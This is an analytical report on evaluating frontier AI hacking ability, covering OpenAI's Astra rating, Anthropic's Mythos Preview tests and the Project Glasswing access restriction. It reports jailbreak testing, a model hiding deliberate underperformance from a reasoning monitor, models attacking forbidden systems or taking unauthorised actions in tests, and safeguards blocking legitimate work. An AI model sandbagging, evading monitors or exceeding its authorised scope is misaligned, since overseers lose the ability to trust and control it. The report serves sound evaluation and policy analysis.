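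The strongest evidence comes from the expert assessments. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that version. On the operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the names of both products.

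Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests. The table compares its main results with others from the system card.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws, all but one of them zero-days, in the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
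| SEC-bench Pro (public) | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript software | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench (public) | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |

The gap is smallest on SEC-bench Pro, which mainly tests finding flaws, so Astra seems to have improved more at turning flaws into working attacks. Irregular also estimated that, at the same price per unit of text, each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower cost matters for an attacker who wants to try many targets.

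The zero-days found in Irregular's tests included flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. Yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's experts had described the browser and operating system in their tests as hardened. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more time and help in OpenAI's tests.

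The evidence does not quite meet a strict reading of the definition. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not show exploits "of all severity levels". Its public summary is also looser than the framework, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" without mentioning severity levels. Still, a model that can break into a current browser in under two days without expert advice is very dangerous in the wrong hands, and a rule that required proof on every kind of critical system before it applied would protect very few of them.

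### What the 91.5% figure leaves out

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra therefore complied with the other 8.5%. The difference between the models is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, about three percentage points either way for Astra and five for Sol.

However, the comparison makes Astra look better than it should. Other AI models wrote these jailbreaks specifically to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be expected to score low. OpenAI had also used one of those models to train Astra. Half of the prompts came from another model that OpenAI had kept out of the training, which makes the test fairer, but OpenAI's headline figure combines both halves. On a separate test based partly on real conversations about cybersecurity, Astra's average safety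 score was slightly lower than Sol's, at 0.970 against 0.983.

The 8.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products, so an ordinary user should find it harder to get dangerous help than it was in the test.

But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. The calculation only shows why an average over single prompts is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker would fare. OpenAI also ran a test in which an attacking model could adapt over several turns. To pass, Astra had to give no unsafe help in any attempt. It again did better than its predecessors.

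The percentage also does not measure how useful the dangerous answers were. To test that, OpenAI checked whether jailbroken versions of Astra could still solve ExploitBench tasks. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no successful exploits, and four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search, which could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added protections against them and continued searching.

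A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the effect on legitimate users matters too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

Refusals also do not stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over what its written reasoning revealed.

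This could weaken future capability ratings. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. Nothing suggests that Astra underperformed on purpose in its cyber tests, where it received the highest rating available. The concern is more serious when a model scores just below a threshold, because OpenAI then has to judge whether the score reflects the model's real ability.

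### How other developers draw the line

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable documents, but their cyber thresholds are quite different. Companies revise these documents often, so this comparison uses the 2025 versions.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single critical level for cyber misuse. A model reached it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Google DeepMind also set a lower alert score in its tests to warn that a model might be approaching that level. The definition of the critical level is closer than OpenAI's to the risk calculations of Murray and colleagues, because it concerns the harm a model would add. It is also harder to check, because a tester can see whether a model has broken into a browser but can only estimate how much extra damage criminals would do with the model.

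The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and suggested that Anthropic might restrict access or release a model in stages if the capability became advanced. That let the company decide how to respond to each model, but outsiders had no defined threshold to judge a model against.

OpenAI's "Critical" level therefore has no exact equivalent at either company. Someone comparing the risk of two developers' models has to look at the test results, and even those are hard to compare when the developers use different tests and scaffolds.

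### A company grading itself

OpenAI writes its thresholds, chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and announces the rating. It also earns money from the models it rates. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule them. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version is not much of a commitment, because it generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

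The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself would decide whether most of these conditions were met.

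The ratings are not the best evidence for the objection. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof, and called Astra Critical on evidence that falls slightly short of the definition. The August rating brought delays and more expensive training. OpenAI could have advertised its model as uniquely powerful, which can also benefit a company, without holding back its own training runs.

OpenAI's handling of the duties that follow from a rating is more worrying. In February it settled a disputed passage in its own favour, in the system card for the model that the passage affected. In July it would not say whether the models in the Hugging Face incident were Critical, when the answer might have obliged it to halt their development. When it called Astra Critical, it already had its new safeguards in place and was two days from release.

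Publishing the framework at least let critics quote its wording back to the company. Under California's law, they don't have to rely on public embarrassment alone. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A model's risks could presumably count as catastrophic under one and not the other.

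Outside testing helps with the measurements, and OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets even though it fits poorly with the Critical rating. But under the framework, OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing, and Irregular's results reached the public through OpenAI's own system card. Irregular could report what Astra did in its tests, but it couldn't decide Astra's rating or whether OpenAI had to stop.

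## How outside evaluators measured Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its own test results the same day. It gave only selected partners access because the model was far better at finding and exploiting flaws than the company's earlier models. On 13 April the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

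Outside evaluators tested the model on puzzles, known flaws in real programs, simulated networks, and the search for new flaws in real software. Each kind of test is closer to a real attack than the one before it, and harder to score fairly.

### Puzzles

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score, since a model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set drawn from four hacking competitions. The model solved every challenge on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer revealed enough about the best models.

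Evaluators call this saturation. When several models score close to the maximum, the test can't show which is best or by how much, so the strongest model looks closer to the others than it is. The practical maximum can also be below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible to solve.

AISI tests models on its own set of challenges, which has four levels of difficulty. For the two hardest levels, AISI averaged the results of five runs, each with a limit of 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

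Puzzle designers make sure there is something to find, so a high score doesn't show whether the model could pick a promising target from thousands of programs or join dozens of steps into one attack.

### Known flaws in real programs

Other benchmarks use real flaws that developers have since patched. The results below come from Anthropic's system card and two posts by its researchers, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 is an earlier Anthropic model.

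| Benchmark | Task | Attempts | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | 1 per flaw | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Write exploits, starting from 50 groups of crashes | 5 per group | 181 of 250 | 2 of several hundred, in an earlier version |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software | 6 per flaw, up to 300 turns each | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
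| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 flaws in various programs | 1 per flaw, two hours each | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 |

CyberGym gives credit for a crash, which shows that the model reached the flaw but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. The other three give full credit only for an exploit that runs the attacker's code. Mythos Preview led by a fairly small margin at causing crashes and by a very large one at writing exploits. The size of its CyberGym lead is uncertain, because Epoch AI used a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap from 16 percentage points to 9.

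Almost all of the 181 successes in the Firefox test used the same two very useful flaws, so the score mainly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise and exploit them. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card's charts, the model then gained full control in only 4.4% of attempts, though it made at least partial progress in 85.2%. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

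ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all in the test's normal setting. Epoch AI therefore counted Mythos Preview's 157 successes against about 584 possible ones, which raises its score from 17% to 27%. Both scores exclude another 69 cases in which the model took control by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Excluding them makes sense for a controlled test, but a real attacker could use either flaw.

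Contamination can inflate any of these scores, as it probably did for Astra on ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. All 12 thefts became public after the training data of every tested model ended, so the models can't have remembered them. Mythos Preview exploited every contract when given eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next model. The dollar figure depends heavily on a few valuable contracts.

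### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a complete attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three of them, and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

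Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies this as the version Anthropic's partners had been using since April, so AISI's first report had underestimated the model the partners already had.

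With only ten attempts, the increase from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times out of ten. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, since no model had completed that range before.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. They lack active defenders and the usual defensive tools, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Scores on them therefore overstate how well a model would do against a company with good security. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Anthropic's system card also mentions an outside test in which an early version found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

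AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges. It also has to contain the models better, since 10 of 122 runs in July included actions it had not authorised, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of undefended targets. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a richer or more patient attacker would probably get further.

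AISI deliberately limits elicitation when it measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It uses 80% reliability, a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

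How far they exceeded them is very uncertain. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell at what length the model would begin to fail.

### Searches of real software

By April, Anthropic had turned to searching for unknown flaws. This avoids contamination, because the model's training data could not have included reports of them. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code of a program in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. They used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches.

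The oldest flaw Claude Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs, which uncovered the bug and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Anthropic also ran its models from about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

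These searches have no success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the programs contain. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the findings in April, when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them. The security contractors it hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. However, Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the sample may not represent the thousands still waiting.

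### Epoch AI's two findings

Epoch AI treated exploiting flaws and finding them as separate questions. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests, then fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, so on the earlier trend a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. The size of the lead is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

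GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which both reported that AISI had found the two models comparable. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to some early comparisons using the weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview and to many of the benchmarks being close to saturation. The gap appeared once testers had the later version and harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

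Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both of those benchmarks itself, so Epoch AI's index is not entirely independent of the developer. But ExploitBench's makers checked the transcripts, and the results from AISI's ranges are broadly consistent with the benchmark scores.

Epoch AI had much less evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, because it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Instead, it looked at the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, just after Anthropic's partners got the model. But those partners also received up to $100 million in free usage. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, and nobody ran that comparison.

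Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that were not real vulnerabilities, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. It might also mean that curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, has few flaws left to find.

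Anthropic's crash tests come closest to a direct comparison. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model from the same year. The improvement is clear but far smaller than the jump in exploitation.

Mythos Preview may still have saved defenders a lot of work. Epoch AI found that it produced fewer false reports than earlier models and judged severity better, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. For a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read, these improvements may be more useful than a longer list of suspected flaws.

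### How much belongs to the scaffold

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests overstate harm and credit the model with abilities that come from the scaffold and the test procedure.

For the first claim, the researchers used a group of small AI models to write 225 attack prompts against each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts asked for help with explosives, a phishing email or breaking into a computer. An AI judge marked 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One researcher then read every response that the judge had marked as a success, looking for concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm. By that standard, 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o had worked, and none of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had. The judge had often counted Claude's refusals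 as successes because they followed the requested format.

The 0% result comes from one person's reading, and that person kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide scored Claude between 1.9% and 11.6%. All three also rated GPT-4o considerably worse, so the difference between the models is better supported than the 0% result.

The experiment is about jailbreak scores, though, and only one of its three tasks involved hacking. It has little bearing on ExploitBench or AISI's ranges, where software checks whether the attack worked and a refusal gets no credit. It is more relevant to figures such as Astra's refusal rate.

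The second experiment is more relevant to Mythos Preview. The researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. With a scaffold that included pattern matching and handmade test inputs, the system found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without those parts, the model did not trigger a crash with any of the flaws, and it identified the right line of code for two.

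The test covered one small program, and the researchers had adjusted the scaffold to it over five versions. Riegler and colleagues concede this and rely on the gap between the two results instead of the perfect score. But they tested only a tiny model, which relied on the scaffold for nearly all of the task, so they can't say whether a strong model would need the same help.

They also cite a study of a tool called AgentFlow, which suggests that scaffolds matter for stronger models too. With the same model, the success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in a web browser, although it needed 192 graphics processors for a week.

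The scaffold doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead, because every model in the main ExploitBench comparison used the same one. Mythos Preview exploited 21 flaws and the others exploited none. The critique better explains why a single score is hard to interpret. A result of 21 out of 41 describes a model with a particular scaffold, budget and instructions, and someone else may do better with the same model. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their scores as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and want whoever assembles a system to be responsible for assessing it.

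One objection to Riegler and colleagues is that good scaffolds take skill to build, so restricting the best models still stops most attackers. They answer that governments worry mainly about states and organised criminals, who have that skill, and that a published scaffold is available to everyone. Both points seem right. Riegler and colleagues themselves call model restrictions necessary but not sufficient.

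### A model below the frontier

Reflection, an American AI company, had its open-weight model Beam tested on private challenges from Irregular, which also tested Astra. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two sets of results.

Reflection ran the first set itself, using 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Forty tested single skills, and 10 were long attacks from Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge and got no partial credit. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. On the 14 hard ones, it had the second-highest total of the open-weight models tested, but no model solved more than six. Beam failed the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50.

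In Irregular's tests, Beam's average success rate was between 43% and 60% in each category of single tasks, but it completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark of long scenarios, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had also scored zero.

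Beam could not finish one realistic attack, even though it scored 43 to 60% on single-skill tests. Those scores alone might have suggested that it was about halfway to being a capable attacker, so single-skill tests are not enough.

Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as Limited, which under its rules means no material increase in the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating therefore depends on what other companies have already released as well as on what Beam can do. Reflection acknowledged that its scaffold was not designed for cybersecurity and that a better one could raise the scores materially, but it doubted that this would change the overall assessment because Beam's results fell so sharply on harder tasks. However, anyone can download Beam and spend months building a better scaffold, so underestimating the risk is a more serious problem for an open-weight model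 than for one its developer can withdraw.

### Scores since April

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of its CyScenarioBench runs and caused a crash in 80% of Anthropic's crash tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, matched or exceeded it across the company's internal cyber tests and clearly beat Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test.

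OpenAI's Astra made the larger advance. Anthropic had welcomed ExploitBench in late May as a test hard enough to measure Mythos Preview, and Astra got a perfect score on it a little over three months later.

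## Project Glasswing and the decision to withhold a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not plan to sell to the public. *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason for withholding it. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and their tests showed that it could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

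No written rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose 2025 version had no formal cyber threshold. The company set the terms of the restriction itself and could end it at any time. OpenAI, by contrast, was acting on commitments it had already published when it slowed its work on Astra four months later.

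### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

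Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

Classifiers monitored how the partners used the model, from routine searches for vulnerabilities to writing computer worms, which hardly anyone has a good reason to do. The classifiers did not block anything, because defenders sometimes need to write exploits too. Anthropic relied on choosing its partners well and noticing misuse afterwards.

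On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements first, and a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

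### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's reasoning depends on three premises:

1. Other companies will soon have models this capable, and some may release them without adequate safeguards.
2. Defenders who get such a model first can repair enough software in the meantime to make a real difference.
3. Anthropic can give defenders access while keeping attackers out.

In April, Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. In June, when it expanded the project, it forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

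The leading competitor moved even faster than that. By the end of April, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete its simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The newer version of Mythos Preview regained some of the lead, but Astra had overtaken it by September. The Decoder reported that AISI also thought these abilities were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a good enough coding model will also have a model that is good at hacking. There is less evidence so far that "many" companies have reached this level, and Reflection's Beam could not finish a single long attack in November.

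However, OpenAI released both of those models with safeguards. The more important date is when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight model. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, who called Glasswing "really necessary", said that was only about six months away. Just Security argued that restricting Mythos Preview might slow the spread of its abilities but would not prevent it.

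The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. By the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Defenders need a head start more if competitors catch up quickly, but they would also be able to fix fewer flaws before that happens.

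The head start is worthwhile even if defenders don't repair everything, because each serious flaw they remove from a widely used program leaves attackers with one fewer way into millions of computers. Defenders may also have had the easier job. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, pointed out that a defender only has to find a flaw, while an attacker also has to exploit it, which is harder for an AI model. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public. Mythos Preview's biggest improvement was in writing exploits, so a general release without safeguards would have reduced the defenders' advantage immediately.

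Events on the first day cast doubt on the third premise. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model through a contractor's systems on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, added that the group had not used it for attacks but reportedly still had access two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That is reassuring about Anthropic's other systems, but the programme was supposed to keep unauthorised users away from the model.

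David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also believed China already had the model, though he offered no evidence beyond the leak. By September, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber use of Claude Mythos.

Leaked access is easier to stop than a leak of the model's parameters, because Anthropic can close an account. The restriction also doesn't have to be perfect, since a few intruders pose a much smaller risk than selling the unguarded model to the public would. But each new partner adds people who might leak access or lose their credentials, so Anthropic could not quadruple the membership in June without adding to this risk.

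### How far the comparison with disclosure goes

Glasswing closely resembles coordinated disclosure, since both give a head start to the people who can fix the software. The closest parallel is the two days when React's developers worked privately with hosting companies before announcing React2Shell. Those companies could protect many customers at once, and Anthropic chose its partners for much the same reason.

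No single maintainer can fix the problem that Mythos Preview creates, whereas React's developers could patch React2Shell. Anthropic reports each flaw under its ordinary disclosure policy, but the separate deadlines don't set a date when all the software will be safe and the model can be released.

In ordinary disclosure, the finder puts pressure on the vendor by setting a deadline. Here, Anthropic controlled the timetable for its own model, and in April it gave no release date. It said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards. It promised only to publish a progress report within 90 days. Partners that were slow to fix their software therefore faced no release date from Anthropic, though another developer could release a similar model at a time nobody could predict.

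Anthropic also makes money when it releases a model. A researcher may gain some reputation from publishing a bug, but that is a much weaker incentive to end the wait.

### Marketing, outsiders and secrecy

OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a fantastic PR move. The $100 million in free usage was also less generous than it sounds, since Anthropic set the price and hoped the partners would become paying customers. Investors, however, took the model seriously. Fortune revealed its existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement public, and shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

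In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He then checked one of Anthropic's claims against OpenBSD's public records. He found a patch from 25 March that matched the flaw Anthropic described, and confirmed that the code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who had recently started getting good AI-written security reports instead of junk. Their experience shows that AI models in general had improved, but it is only limited evidence about Mythos Preview in particular.

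AISI's tests are better evidence because Anthropic did not run them. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and Epoch AI also found little proof of a leap in that ability. But both AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review support Anthropic's claim about exploits. The warning was probably good marketing and mostly true. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model, a large cost if its only aim was publicity.

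The complaint about organisations left without access is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access for two months, and argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company without access has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had it from the start. Lindner worried that smaller companies in general would struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks.

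The usual reply is that the partners maintain software that everyone uses. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small business benefits without using the model. An unrestricted release would also have given the model to that business's attackers, who would probably have used it sooner. This is a good argument for shared software, but it doesn't cover a hospital with flaws in a system it wrote itself. Anthropic did start offering other security teams the tools it had built for Glasswing, to use with its public models. It had let in about 200 organisations by June, when it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

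Schneier also objected that Anthropic refused to release details and asked for trust instead. Anthropic answered that describing unpatched flaws would put users at risk, so the public evidence would always lag behind what the model had found. That justifies keeping the flaws secret, but not withholding how much computing the partners used or how many of the same flaws an older model would have found on the same budget. Anthropic could have published those figures without helping attackers, and they would have done much to settle the argument about hype.

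### Why the general withholding ended in June

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June, it repeated that it had not yet developed them. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now strong enough.

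It described a change in the safeguards and did not claim that defenders had repaired enough software. New classifiers passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and both Anthropic and outside testers had tried to bypass them. Anthropic would also keep records of all use for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

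That still doesn't explain how the safeguards went from "yet to develop" to "robust enough" in a week. They may have been nearly finished on 2 June. Anthropic also seems to have settled for less than it wanted. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but the ones it released a week later were, by its own account, stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

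Anthropic could perhaps have released a heavily restricted version a little earlier than June, but blocking too much doesn't help if attackers can still get around the block. In April, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which seems sensible.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, at less than half the price. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the publicly released Fable 5, but without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic was therefore still withholding the model's most dangerous abilities from the public, and the defenders' head start now depended on Fable 5's classifiers as well as on limiting access to Mythos 5. It also depended on the US government, whose export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the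 foreign partners did.

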